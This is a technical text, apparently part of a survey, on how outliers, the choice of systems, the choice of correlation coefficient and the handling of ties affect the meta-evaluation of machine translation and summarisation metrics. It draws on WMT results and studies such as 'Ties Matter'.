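| Coefficient | A to E | A to F |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's $r$ | −0.14 | 0.99 |
| Spearman's $\rho$ | −0.10 | 0.38 |
| Kendall's $\tau_b$ | −0.11 | 0.28 |

For A to E, the numerator of Pearson's $r$ (the sum of the products of deviations) is only −1. F is 32 points below their average human score and 20.4 points below their average metric score, so adding it increases the numerator by $\frac{5}{6} \times 32 \times 20.4 = 544$, where the factor of 5/6 allows for F's effect on the averages. F also accounts for nearly all of the variance in both sets of scores. The data are therefore nearly equivalent to two points, F and the cluster of the other five, and $r$ is close to 1 because two points always lie on a straight line and F is lower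 on both scores.

Spearman's $\rho$ does not depend on how far F is behind the others. F comes last in both rankings, which adds some agreement to the ranks of the other five systems, which have almost none. For $\tau_b$, F adds five pairs, and the metric orders all of them correctly. This raises the number of concordant pairs from 4 to 9 and leaves the discordant pairs at 5, so $\tau_b$ is $4/\sqrt{14 \times 15}$, or 0.28. Pairwise accuracy rises from 40% to 60%.

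An outlier has less effect on the rank coefficients when there are more systems. If a metric's ranking of $n$ systems has a $\tau$ of zero, adding one system that it correctly ranks last raises $\tau$ to $2/(n+1)$, which is 0.33 when $n$ is 5 and 0.10 when $n$ is 20.

Pearson's $r$ has no such limit. Suppose that the metric and human scores of $n$ systems are uncorrelated, and that a new system is $k$ standard deviations below the average of the others on both. The correlation then becomes

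$$r = \frac{k^2}{k^2 + n + 1}$$

With twenty other systems, an outlier 3 standard deviations away gives a correlation of 0.30. The correlation rises to 0.54 at 5 standard deviations and 0.83 at 10. System F is at least 20 standard deviations below the others on both scores.

An outlier can also make a metric look much worse. If F's metric score were 70 instead of 30 and the other five systems' scores stayed the same, Pearson's $r$ would be −0.99.

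### A rule for finding outliers

Mathur and colleagues measured how much outliers affected the system-level results of the WMT 2019 metrics task. Each system's human score was the average of its direct assessments, typically 1,500 to 2,500 where enough annotators were available. The metrics included BLEU, TER, chrF, ESIM and two versions of YiSi. YiSi-1 uses a neural language model to compare the meaning of a translation with that of a reference. YiSi-2 compares the translation with the source sentence instead, so it doesn't need a reference.

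To decide which systems counted as outliers, the researchers used a rule based on medians. If $z_i$ is the human score of system $i$, the rule has three steps:

1. Calculate the median absolute deviation, $\text{MAD} = 1.483 \times \text{median}\big(|z_i - \text{median}(z)|\big)$.
2. Express each system's distance from the median in these units, $d_i = (z_i - \text{median}(z))/\text{MAD}$.
3. Remove every system for which $d_i$ is above 2.5 or below −2.5.

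Multiplying the MAD by 1.483 makes it equal to the standard deviation when scores are normally distributed, so the cutoff corresponds to about 2.5 standard deviations.

A simpler rule would use the mean and the ordinary standard deviation, but an outlier distorts both. In the example, F lowers the mean to 66.7 and raises the standard deviation to 13.1. F is then only 2.03 standard deviations below the mean, so a cutoff of 2.5 would miss it. In a set of fewer than nine systems, none can be more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean. With the median rule, the median is 71.5 and the MAD is 2.2, so F has a value of −14.2, while every other system is within 1.1 of zero.

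Other statistical methods look for outliers in both variables at once. Mathur and colleagues rejected these because a system with an unusual combination of metric and human scores may be one that the metric has misjudged, and removing it would hide the mistake. Finding outliers from human scores alone also means that every metric is tested on the same remaining systems.

### WMT 2019 with and without the outliers

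Under the rule, 12 of the 18 language pairs had outliers. The table gives Pearson correlations for five of these pairs before and after the outliers were removed.

| Language pair | Systems | BLEU | ESIM | YiSi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 22 → 20 | 0.97 → 0.81 | 0.99 → 0.93 | 0.92 → −0.01 |
| English–Kazakh | 11 → 9 | 0.85 → 0.58 | 0.98 → 0.90 | 0.34 → 0.69 |
| English–Russian | 12 → 11 | 0.98 → 0.95 | 0.99 → 0.99 | −0.77 → 0.13 |
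| Lithuanian–English | 11 → 10 | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.44 → 0.35 |
| Gujarati–English | 11 → 10 | 0.83 → 0.97 | 0.88 → 0.99 | −0.57 → 0.82 |

For English to German, BLEU seemed almost as good as ESIM over all 22 systems, with a correlation with human judgement only 0.02 lower. Without the two outliers, the difference grew to 0.12. These BLEU scores come from sacreBLEU, a standard implementation. With another implementation, removing the outliers lowered BLEU's correlation even more, from 0.92 to 0.42.

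YiSi-2 is the most extreme case. Its correlation for English–German was 0.92 because it gave the weakest system a low score, but its scores for the remaining systems were unrelated to their quality. For English–Russian, its correlation was −0.77 because it gave one poor system a very high score. Its scores for the other 11 systems had almost no relationship to their quality.

Range restriction can account for the other falls in English to German. For all five metrics that use a reference, the formula predicts the observed fall if removing the outliers reduced the standard deviation of the human scores to between 0.33 and 0.39 of its original value. BLEU's fall from 0.97 to 0.81 is therefore consistent with a metric that makes errors of the same size across the range of quality. The same reduction would have lowered YiSi-2's correlation from 0.92 to between 0.6 and 0.7, but it fell further,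 which suggests that the 0.92 came almost entirely from the outliers.

Mathur and colleagues also drew repeated random samples of ten from the 22 English–German systems. Whenever a sample included the weakest system, every metric in the test had a correlation above 0.97. When a sample included neither outlier, the correlations depended much more on which systems were in it, and ESIM and YiSi-1 usually did much better than BLEU. A random sample of ten includes the weakest system 45% of the time, so if only ten of these systems had entered the competition, BLEU would have had a roughly even chance of looking as good as ESIM.

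An outlier doesn't always change the correlation much. For Lithuanian to English, the reference-based metrics had correlations of at least 0.93 both with the outlier and on the other ten systems alone.

### Outliers that expose a metric's mistakes

For Gujarati to English, removing the outlier raised the correlation of every metric in the table. Most metrics had scored this system too high, so removing it discarded their largest error. A user who saw only BLEU's correlation without the outlier, 0.97, would not know that BLEU had misjudged one of the 11 systems.

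Mathur and colleagues acknowledge that reporting only the correlation without outliers is not ideal, but their recommendations tell researchers to remove outliers before calculating Pearson's $r$ and do not mention the correlation for all systems. The following year's report, *Results of the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (Mathur, Wei and colleagues, 2020), adopts the rule but gives the correlations both with and without outliers. It describes the cutoff of 2.5 as subjective, and the organisers overrode it for some systems close to it.

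Removing outliers also changed correlations widely in 2020. For English to Czech, removing two outliers from the 12 systems lowered BLEU's correlation from 0.825 to 0.390. For English to Japanese, removing two of 11 systems raised TER's correlation from 0.297 to 0.801. In summarisation, *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025) found that for Indian languages, removing outliers usually raised metrics' correlations with human ratings of how well a summary covers the content.

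An older example shows how much information one unusual system can carry. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, examined seven entries in a 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation run by the US standards institute NIST. The entry that human judges ranked first came only sixth on BLEU. The researchers report $R^2$, the square of Pearson's $r$:

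| BLEU compared with ratings of | All seven entries | Without the unusual entry |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | 0.14 | 0.87 |
| Fluency | 0.002 | 0.742 |

Adequacy is how much of the original meaning a translation conveys, and fluency is how natural and grammatical it is. For the unusual entry, English speakers working without the Arabic text chose among machine translations of each phrase and edited the result. Their sentences were good but didn't always use the same words as the reference translations, so BLEU underrated them.

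The other six entries were all statistical systems of the same type, trained on the same texts, and developers had tuned most of them to maximise BLEU. The $R^2$ of 0.87 fairly describes how well BLEU ranked such systems, but the 0.14 with the unusual entry included shows the risk of using BLEU to compare them with other kinds of system. Discarding that entry as an outlier would hide this risk.

It can also be unclear whether the metric or the study is at fault. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) asked five experts to rank reports that six systems wrote in answer to research questions, mostly in computer science. They compared the rankings with scores from ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark that uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge. The system-level $\tau_b$ was 0.40 with all six systems but 0.70 without Elicit, a commercial research assistant. On the comparisons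 where the experts agreed, removing Elicit raised it from 0.60 to 1.00.

The experts ranked Elicit fifth overall, while the judge ranked it second. The two rankings order four of the 15 pairs of systems differently, and three of those four pairs include Elicit. Because the experts ranked another system below Elicit, an outlier rule based on human scores alone might well keep it in the data.

Hwang and colleagues suspect that they may have caused part of the disagreement by converting all the reports to the same format, so that Elicit's reports no longer looked as intended. If that lowered the experts' ratings, 0.70 is the better estimate of the judge's quality. But if the judge does overrate Elicit, leaving Elicit out hides a serious error. Reporting both values and naming the system responsible lets readers decide.

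Even two correlations can't show everything about a metric's errors. Mathur and colleagues recommend plotting the metric scores against the human scores, since very different patterns can have the same correlation. A plot of the six-system example would clearly show that the 0.99 depends on F.

### The types of system in the test

The choice of systems may favour one metric over another even when a test set has no obvious outlier. Hwang and colleagues compared the judge with the experts on different selections from their six systems. On the two best systems, the judge agreed with the experts about which report was better, or that they were tied, in 43.4% of comparisons. On the best and worst systems, it agreed with them in 83.7%. The experts also agreed with one another more often on the second pair (73.1%) than on the first (55.3%), so part of the difference arises because the two best systems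 are harder for anyone to compare.

Systems can also make different kinds of error, which affect some metrics more than others. Callison-Burch and colleagues tested this with Systran, a French-to-English translation program that used hand-written rules. They compared it with two statistical systems, one trained on a full set of parallel texts and the other on 1/64 of it. They chose the weaker statistical system because its BLEU score was close to Systran's but slightly higher. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system, and their ratings showed that BLEU had greatly underestimated Systran's quality.

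Rule-based systems may therefore explain some of BLEU's poor results in the early years of WMT. BLEU's correlation with human scores for translation between English and German varied from year to year between 2006 and 2016. It was low for most of 2006 to 2012, and Mathur and colleagues suggest this may be because strong rule-based systems took part and tended to get low BLEU scores. By 2016, few rule-based systems were left, and human judges preferred the statistical systems to most of those, so the correlation could improve even though BLEU had hardly changed since 2002. However, many other things changed in those years, and the suggestion remains untested.

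### Why the mix of systems can favour adequacy

The mix of systems can also determine which aspect of quality a metric must measure to do well. Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, studied this in five WMT datasets from 2023 and 2024. They divided the experts' error points between adequacy errors, such as mistranslations and omissions, and fluency errors, such as bad grammar and awkward style. A system's total score is almost exactly the sum of the two parts.

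When adequacy and fluency are added into a total score, the one that varies more between systems has more influence on the ranking. Across the five datasets, the average variance between systems was 0.36 for adequacy and 0.12 for fluency. If the two were uncorrelated, a metric that measured adequacy perfectly and ignored fluency would have a Pearson correlation with the total of $\sqrt{0.36/0.48}$, or 0.87. A metric that measured only fluency, also perfectly, would reach $\sqrt{0.12/0.48}$, or 0.50. With systems that varied more in fluency, the fluency metric could have the higher correlation.

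In the real data, adequacy and fluency are related, but they still rank 26% to 33% of system pairs differently. The ranking by total score matches the adequacy ranking in 86% of those pairs.

Shayegh and colleagues distinguish two possible reasons for the larger variance in adequacy. The scoring scheme may simply give adequacy errors heavier penalties, which reflects experts' views of what matters in a translation. Alternatively, the systems that happened to take part may differ more in adequacy than in fluency. To measure the effect of the choice of systems, the researchers used the F-statistic, which compares the variation between systems with the variation within them. With $M$ inputs and a score $s_{ij}$ for system $i$ on input $j$, its standard form is

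$$F = \frac{M \times \text{variance of the system averages } \bar{s}_i}{\text{average variance of } s_{ij} \text{ within a system}}$$

Doubling every adequacy penalty would multiply both the numerator and the denominator of the F-statistic by four, so the weight of the penalties cancels out. The average F was 38.5 for adequacy and 7.7 for fluency, and adequacy had the higher value in all five datasets. The difference was largest for Chinese to English in 2023 (80.6 and 12.9) and smallest for English to German in 2024 (13.7 and 9.5). Shayegh and colleagues conclude that the choice of systems favours metrics that measure adequacy. However, inconsistent ratings also increase the variation within systems, so F will understate how much the systems differ in fluency if experts rate fluency less consistently than adequacy.

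### Building a balanced set of systems

To control the mix, the researchers created artificial systems from the existing translations. They ranked the $K$ systems' translations of each sentence by adequacy, then built one artificial system from the most adequate translation of every sentence, another from the second most adequate, and so on down to the least adequate. The resulting $K$ systems differ greatly in adequacy. Ranking by fluency instead produces another $K$ systems that differ greatly in fluency. The method needs no new ratings because experts have already scored every translation.

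Shayegh and colleagues combined the two artificial groups, without the original systems, which gave average F values of 93.6 for adequacy and 72.4 for fluency. They then retested the metrics on this balanced set. The table shows average pairwise accuracy at the system level for some of the metrics, with ranks out of 13 in brackets. CometKiwi XXL is a large learned metric that doesn't use a reference. The researchers trained the other three on expert annotations, using only adequacy errors for AdequacyX, only fluency errors for FluencyX, and both for their version of MetricX.

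| Metric | Original systems | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi XXL | 0.889 (1) | 0.805 (7) |
| AdequacyX | 0.881 (4) | 0.847 (1) |
| MetricX, retrained | 0.862 (7) | 0.833 (3) |
| FluencyX | 0.697 (13) | 0.676 (12) |

CometKiwi XXL led the retrained MetricX by 0.027 on the original systems and trailed it by 0.028 on the balanced set. Its original lead seems to have come from the pairs in which one system was more adequate and the other more fluent. CometKiwi XXL scored the more adequate system higher in 78% of these pairs, compared with 58% for MetricX. On the other pairs, MetricX was slightly more accurate.

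Differences of this size can change which metric wins a competition, but the balanced set did not help every fluency metric or hurt every adequacy metric. AdequacyX rose to first place, and FluencyX remained near the bottom. One reason is that even in the balanced set, the total score agreed with adequacy in 74% of the pairs where adequacy and fluency disagreed. CometKiwi XXL's accuracy also fell from 92% to 87% on pairs where adequacy and fluency agreed, so its bias toward adequacy can't be the only reason it dropped.

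The artificial systems are also unrealistic, because no real system produces the best available translation of every sentence. Shayegh and colleagues say they use the balanced set only for analysis. They found that results for individual datasets were much noisier than the averages.

Studies disagree about whether metrics are better at measuring adequacy or fluency, and differences in the choice of systems might help explain why. Oliva and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Stent and colleagues that found metrics better suited to adequacy, and a 2009 study by Reiter and Belz in which most metrics correlated more strongly with fluency than with accuracy. Two studies using the same metrics could reach opposite conclusions if the systems differed mainly in adequacy in one study and mainly in fluency in the other.

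Shayegh and colleagues take no position on whether evaluations should correct for the mix of systems. If a research group's candidate systems differ mainly in how accurately they convey meaning, the most relevant test uses systems that differ in the same way. If the candidates all convey meaning well but differ in style, a high correlation on the original WMT systems is much weaker evidence that the metric will pick the best candidate.

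## What changes between Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

In the earlier example, adding one very poor system to five close ones raised Pearson's $r$ from −0.14 to 0.99 but Kendall's $\tau_b$ only from −0.11 to 0.28. The coefficients differ this much because Pearson's $r$ depends on how far the scores are from a straight line, Spearman's $\rho$ on how many places each system moves between the two rankings, and Kendall's $\tau$ on how many pairs of systems are in the wrong order.

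### What each coefficient penalises

Suppose human raters give five systems scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Four invented metrics score the same systems, and their scores are listed in the same order.

| Metric | Scores | $r$ | $\rho$ | $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curved | 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10, 100 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Narrow swaps | 1.6, 1.5, 3.6, 3.5, 5 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Wide swaps | 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
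| One system displaced | 3, 1, 2, 4, 5 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The curved metric ranks the systems perfectly, but its scores grow tenfold at each step, so they don't follow a straight line. Taking logarithms of the scores would raise $r$ to 1 without changing the ranking. The curve doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know which system is better, but it would mislead someone who uses the metric to judge the size of an improvement, because the step from the worst system to the next adds 0.09 points and the step to the best adds 90.

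The other three metrics each put two of the ten pairs in the wrong order, so $\tau$ is 0.60 for all of them. Pearson's $r$ is highest for the narrow swaps, where the metric scores of the swapped systems differ by only 0.1. Spearman's $\rho$ does not depend on that gap, but it squares rank differences, so moving one system by two places lowers $\rho$ more than swapping two pairs of neighbours.

*Ties Matter*, by Deutsch and colleagues, similarly contrasts a noisy, roughly linear metric with one that ranks perfectly but is nonlinear. It recommends reporting both Pearson and Kendall when an application needs correct rankings and scores proportional to quality.

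### Converting one coefficient into another

The three coefficients give different values for the same metric even when its relationship to human scores is linear and there are no outliers. If the scores are jointly normal, a short geometric argument gives the relation between Pearson's $r$ and Kendall's $\tau$.

Take two systems at random. Let $u$ be the difference between their human scores and $v$ the difference between their metric scores, each divided by its standard deviation. Then

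$$v = r\,u + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;w$$

where $w$ is a standard normal variable independent of $u$. The point $(u, w)$ is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. Half of all directions make $u$ positive. Another half, rotated from the first by the angle $\arccos r$, make $v$ positive. The two signs differ in two wedges of that angle, which cover a share $\arccos(r)/\pi$ of the circle. This is the probability that the metric orders the pair wrongly. Since $\tau$ is the share of correctly ordered pairs minus the share of wrongly ordered ones,

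$$\tau = 1 - \frac{2\arccos r}{\pi} = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r$$

The corresponding formula for Spearman's coefficient is $\rho = \frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{r}{2}$.

| $r$ | $\rho$ | $\tau$ | Pairs in the correct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 60% |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 75% |
| 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 86% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 95% |

Spearman's $\rho$ stays close to $r$, but $\tau$ is much lower over most of the range. A $\tau$ of 0.5 corresponds to an $r$ of 0.71, so a reader who sees a $\tau$ of 0.5 for one metric and an $r$ of 0.6 for another might wrongly prefer the second.

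The conversion can also reveal unusual data. In the six-system example, an $r$ of 0.99 would imply a $\tau$ of 0.91, but the actual $\tau$ was only 0.28 because the outlier had inflated $r$. For the curved metric, an $r$ of 0.76 would imply a $\tau$ of 0.55, but the actual $\tau$ was 1. A large discrepancy in either direction is a reason to plot the scores, though chance can also produce one when there are only a few systems.

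### Why WMT changed its coefficient

The WMT organisers ranked metrics by Spearman's $\rho$ at the system level until 2013. In *Results of the WMT13 Metrics Shared Task*, Macháček and Bojar (2013) called the coefficient too harsh because it penalises a metric as much for swapping two nearly equal systems as for swapping two very different ones. They computed three alternatives for comparison. The first was Pearson's $r$, the second replaced the human scores with groups of systems that the ratings couldn't separate, and the third gave each system the average rank of all the systems not significantly different from it.

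The choice of coefficient affected which metric ranked first. For translation out of English, SimpBLEU-Recall had the highest average $\rho$ of the metrics that covered all five languages, LEPOR had the highest $r$, and a version of NIST had the highest correlation with the groups. The differences were small. SimpBLEU-Recall and LEPOR scored 0.851 and 0.850 on $\rho$, where the confidence intervals extended about 0.02 either way, and 0.844 and 0.854 on $r$.

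The following year, Macháček and Bojar (2014) made Pearson's $r$ the main measure in *Results of the WMT14 Metrics Shared Task*. They knew that it also penalises curved relationships, but expected metrics to behave almost linearly over the small range of quality among the competing systems.

Pearson's $r$ did not solve the problem of close systems. For English to German, 18 systems of similar quality took part, and every metric's $r$ was between 0.19 and 0.36. BLEU's was 0.22, while its average for the other four languages was 0.95. Macháček and Bojar left English to German out of the averages. Swapping two close systems has little effect on Pearson's $r$ only if the set also includes systems that are far apart in quality.

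It also made the results sensitive to outliers, as the reanalysis of WMT 2019 showed. In 2021 the organisers adopted pairwise accuracy, which Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, had used to test metrics on 2.3 million human judgements of sentences from 4,380 systems. Their argument was that people mostly use metrics to decide which of two systems is better, so a test should count how often the metric gets that decision right. *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, a later study of how large a score difference must be, uses the same measure, which *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (2024) defines by the signs of the two differences:

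$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{\text{system pairs where the metric and human differences have the same sign}}{\text{all system pairs}}$$

Without ties, pairwise accuracy is $(1+\tau)/2$, so for one set of systems it is a rescaled Kendall's $\tau$. Its advantage is that correct decisions can be added up across languages, whereas an average of correlations is hard to interpret because their ranges differ between datasets. Languages with more systems count for more in the total, because 20 systems form 190 pairs but 10 form only 45.

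The objection raised in 2013 also applies to pairwise accuracy, which penalises a wrong decision about two nearly equal systems as much as any other. Since 2024 the organisers have used soft pairwise accuracy, which also takes into account how clearly the scores separate each pair. They dropped Pearson's $r$ from the task the same year.

### How the variants of Kendall's τ count ties

Two translations of the same sentence often get the same human score, whereas two systems rarely have exactly the same average score. In the WMT 2022 English-to-German data, 53% of the pairs of translations of the same sentence are tied. In most of these pairs, the experts found no errors in either translation.

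Kendall's $\tau$ needs a rule for tied pairs, and WMT has changed the rule several times. The table uses the symbols from the formula for $\tau_b$, where $T_z$ counts pairs tied only in the human scores and $T_x$ counts pairs tied only in the metric scores. It also adds $T_{xz}$ for pairs tied in both.

| WMT years | Formula | Effect of a tie in the metric scores only |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012, 2017–2020 | $(C-D-T_x)/(C+D+T_x)$ | Counts as a wrong order |
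| 2013 | $(C-D)/(C+D)$ | Removes the pair |
| 2014–2016 | $(C-D)/(C+D+T_x)$ | Counts halfway between right and wrong |
| 2021–2022 | $\tau_b$ | Reduces the value by enlarging the denominator |
| From 2023 | $(C+T_{xz})/(C+D+T_z+T_x+T_{xz})$ | Counts as a wrong decision |

The last formula is a pairwise accuracy that gives credit for correctly predicted ties. Before 2021, the formulas ignored every pair that the human raters had tied.

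The 2013 rule left pairs that a metric scored equally out of the denominator of $\tau$, because Macháček and Bojar thought a metric should be penalized less for having no preference than for preferring the worse translation. But a metric could then raise its $\tau$ by giving both translations in a hard pair the same score, so in 2014 they put those pairs back into the denominator.

They also considered giving credit for ties that matched the human ones, but rejected this because a metric that gave every translation the same score would then get a result equal to the proportion of human ties. That would have made it one of the best metrics of 2013. Deutsch and colleagues returned to the idea nine years later.

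### A small example with ties

Suppose the human scores for six translations are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2, where higher is better. They form 15 pairs, six of which are tied. The table compares four metrics, the first and third of which come from *Ties Matter*. The last column gives the accuracy after the calibration explained below.

| Metric scores | $\tau_b$ | $\tau$, 2010 rule | $\tau$, 2013 rule | $\tau$, 2014 rule | Accuracy | Calibrated accuracy |
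|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 4, 5 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The first metric's only mistake is reversing the two best translations, while the second gives those two the same score. Only the 2010 rule and pairwise accuracy penalise the reversal and the tie equally. Under the 2013 rule, the second metric looks perfect because the rule leaves out the tied pair, the only one it failed to rank correctly.

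The third metric gives different scores to four translations that humans rated equally good. It still gets a perfect score under all three older rules because they exclude pairs that humans tied. Its accuracy is only 0.60, since it predicts none of the six ties. The fourth metric has the same accuracy, which seems unfair because its scores for those four translations differ only by tiny amounts.

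### Why whole-number judges are affected

A learned metric that outputs a decimal number almost never gives two translations exactly the same score, but a language-model judge that outputs a whole number often does. For English to German in 2022, the learned metrics MetricX and COMET-22 tied 0.7% and 1.3% of pairs. GEMBA, here a prompt asking GPT-4 for a quality score, tied 69.6%, and MaTESe, which marks errors and adds up their penalties, tied 71.9%.

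Error-based scoring is still in use. The WMT (2026) instructions convert marked errors into a quality score by subtracting 10 points from 100 for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one. All translations in which a system finds no errors therefore tie at 100.

Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo's scores tied in 45% of cases on a scale from 1 to 5 and in 22% on a scale from 0 to 100. When they let the model vary its answers and averaged ten ratings of each output, ties fell to 18% and 2%, respectively. Two research groups could therefore get different values of $\tau$ from the same model and data just by using different scales or averaging different numbers of ratings.

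The table shows how much the treatment of ties matters on the WMT 2022 data. All the measures compare translations of the same English sentence. The brackets give each metric's rank out of 18, and the 18 include a constant metric, which gives every translation the same score.

| Metric | $\tau_b$ | $\tau$, 2010 rule | Accuracy | Calibrated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX | 0.270 (4) | 0.381 (1) | 0.325 (11) | 0.605 (1) |
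| COMET-22 | 0.258 (5) | 0.366 (2) | 0.325 (12) | 0.594 (3) |
| MaTESe | 0.281 (2) | −0.459 (16) | 0.582 (1) | 0.582 (4) |
| GEMBA, GPT-4 | 0.322 (1) | −0.367 (15) | 0.567 (3) | 0.573 (6) |
| Constant metric | 0.000 (17) | −1.000 (18) | 0.534 (4) | 0.534 (18) |

GEMBA ranks first under $\tau_b$ but 15th under the 2010 rule. The 2010 rule penalises ties so heavily that breaking them at random would raise MaTESe's $\tau$ from −0.459 to about 0.15, even though random tie-breaking adds no information.

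The high values of $\tau_b$ have a different flaw. If a metric gives every translation of a sentence the same score, $\tau_b$ is zero divided by zero and therefore undefined, so researchers usually leave that sentence out of the average. MaTESe's $\tau_b$ is averaged over 773 sentences and MetricX's over 1,133. On those 773 sentences, MetricX has the higher value, 0.296 to 0.281.

Developers could exploit this deliberately. Deutsch and colleagues rounded MetricX's scores into a few equal bins, which tied many close pairs and removed sentences from the average when all their scores became equal. MetricX's $\tau_b$ rose substantially, although the rounded scores contained less information than the originals. Pearson's $r$ and Spearman's $\rho$ are also undefined for constant scores, so their within-input averages can be exploited in the same way.

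The problem remains relevant for newer competitions such as IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, which uses $\tau_b$ to test how well metrics for translated speech rank translations of the same source. This $\tau_b$ is easier to interpret when reported with the number of sources included in each metric's average.

### Pairwise accuracy with tie calibration

Crediting correct ties removes the undefined cases, because every pair counts as right or wrong. It also puts MetricX below the constant metric, as the table's uncalibrated accuracy shows. MetricX almost never predicts a tie, so it is marked wrong on nearly all of the 53% of pairs that are tied in the human scores.

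Deutsch and colleagues correct for this with tie calibration. The procedure finds a threshold $\epsilon$ for each metric and treats any two translations whose metric scores differ by no more than $\epsilon$ as tied:

1. For every pair, calculate the difference between the two metric scores, and sort the pairs by that difference.
2. Start with $\epsilon = 0$ and raise it to each observed difference in turn, turning more pairs into ties.
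3. Recalculate the pairwise accuracy at each step, and keep the $\epsilon$ that gives the highest value.

In the small example, a threshold of 0.3 lets the fourth metric get all six ties right and keep the other nine pairs in the correct order, so its accuracy rises to 1. The third metric gains much less, because a threshold of 1 gets three ties right but turns two correctly ordered pairs into ties, for a total of 10 out of 15. Its scores differ as much between equal translations as between unequal ones, which no threshold can correct.

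Calibration also resolves the objection to giving credit for ties. The constant metric still scores 0.534, but no calibrated metric can score lower, because a large enough threshold turns any metric into a constant one. The constant metric's score is therefore the baseline for judging the others. MetricX's 0.605 is only about 15% of the way from 0.534 to a perfect score. For English to Russian, its calibrated accuracy is almost the same, 0.606, but fewer pairs are tied and the constant metric scores only 0.444, so MetricX is about 29% of the way from there to a perfect score.

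Researchers choose the threshold using the same data they use to rank the metrics. This is unlikely to inflate the accuracy much, because they fit only one number to about 120,000 pairs, but the threshold may not suit another dataset. Deutsch and colleagues tested this with BLEURT-20, another learned metric, on data from 2021 and 2022. For English to German, applying one year's threshold to the other year's data changed the accuracy by about 2% of its value. For Chinese to English, the threshold did not transfer well, probably because the share of pairs that human raters tied had risen from 23% to 41%. The published $\epsilon$ is therefore not a general rule for when a score difference is too small to matter.

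Most human ties are between two error-free translations, so calibrated accuracy partly measures how well a metric detects them. COMET-22 was much better at predicting ties than at ordering the remaining pairs. Someone who needs to choose between two flawed translations should look separately at the pairs with different human scores. Deutsch and colleagues suggest reporting the share of these pairs that the metric orders correctly, both out of all of them and out of only those the metric doesn't tie.

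### When human ties are unreliable

Rewarding a metric for predicting ties makes sense only if tied outputs are about equally good. Deutsch and colleagues trust the ties in recent WMT data because expert translators look for specific errors, and two translations without errors are plausibly equal. They consider the older crowd ratings less reliable. When the WMT organisers used those ratings to compare single translations, they kept only pairs with a large difference in score.

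Gao and colleagues warn that ties on coarse scales, such as ratings from 1 to 5, may not be reliable. A rater who must choose a whole number might give a 4 to two summaries that she would rate 3.6 and 4.4 on a finer scale, and a 5 to a third that she would rate 4.6. The first two tie despite differing by 0.8, while the second and third get different ratings despite differing by only 0.2. A metric that detects the difference between the tied summaries would lose credit for scoring them differently, even though it is more precise than the rater.

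The proportion of ties also depends on what raters are asked. In SummEval, the average of three ratings can take 13 values. For coherence, 10% of pairs tie. For consistency, meaning whether the summary agrees with the article, 67% tie because most summaries get nearly full marks. In one set of chatbot conversations, raters answered yes or no to whether a reply was understandable, and 84% of pairs tied. If ties counted as correct, a metric that gave every reply the same score would be right about 84% of the time.

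With such data it is safer to leave out pairs that the raters tied, but keep in the denominator those that only the metric tied, as WMT did in 2014. This discards evidence of whether a metric recognises equally good outputs, but a coarse scale provides little reliable evidence of that.

### Twelve measures compared

Gao and colleagues first compared the 12 correlation measures on SummEval, then extended the comparison to 30 subsets of six datasets covering summaries, translations, stories, dialogue and descriptions of data. Eighteen of the 32 evaluation metrics were OpenAI models with different rating scales and sampling settings.

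They first tested discriminative power, or how clearly a measure separates two metrics. For each of the 496 pairs of metrics, they calculated the difference between the two metrics' correlations with human scores. They then swapped the two metrics' scores at random, output by output, and recalculated the difference, repeating this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the difference was larger than the original one. A lower average p-value over all pairs means that the measure separates metrics more clearly.

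Ranking consistency is Kendall's $\tau$ between the rankings of the 32 metrics on two random halves of the inputs, averaged over 1,000 splits, and higher is better.

| Grouping | Coefficient | Average p-value | Ranking consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Pearson | 0.107 | 0.774 |
| Pooled | Spearman | 0.118 | 0.770 |
| Pooled | Kendall | 0.125 | 0.753 |
| Within-input | Pearson | 0.128 | 0.768 |
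| Within-input | Spearman | 0.150 | 0.738 |
| Within-input | Kendall | 0.149 | 0.739 |
| Within-system | Pearson | 0.168 | 0.653 |
| Within-system | Spearman | 0.180 | 0.643 |
| Within-system | Kendall | 0.192 | 0.618 |
| System-level | Pearson | 0.136 | 0.698 |
| System-level | Spearman | 0.339 | 0.485 |
| System-level | Kendall | 0.381 | 0.486 |

Pooled Pearson is best on both tests. System-level Kendall has the worst discriminative power and almost the worst consistency.

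Much of the gap at the system level comes from the number of systems. Twenty of the 30 subsets have only five or six systems. Five systems form ten pairs, so without ties $\tau$ can take only 11 values, and many of the 32 metrics must share a value. The average p-value for system-level Kendall is 0.44 on these 20 subsets and 0.26 on the ten subsets with 16 systems. Even 0.26 is well above the average of 0.10 for system-level Pearson. Pearson's $r$ can separate two metrics that rank the systems identically, but the difference may reflect a curve in the scores or one extreme system, not which metric ranks systems better.

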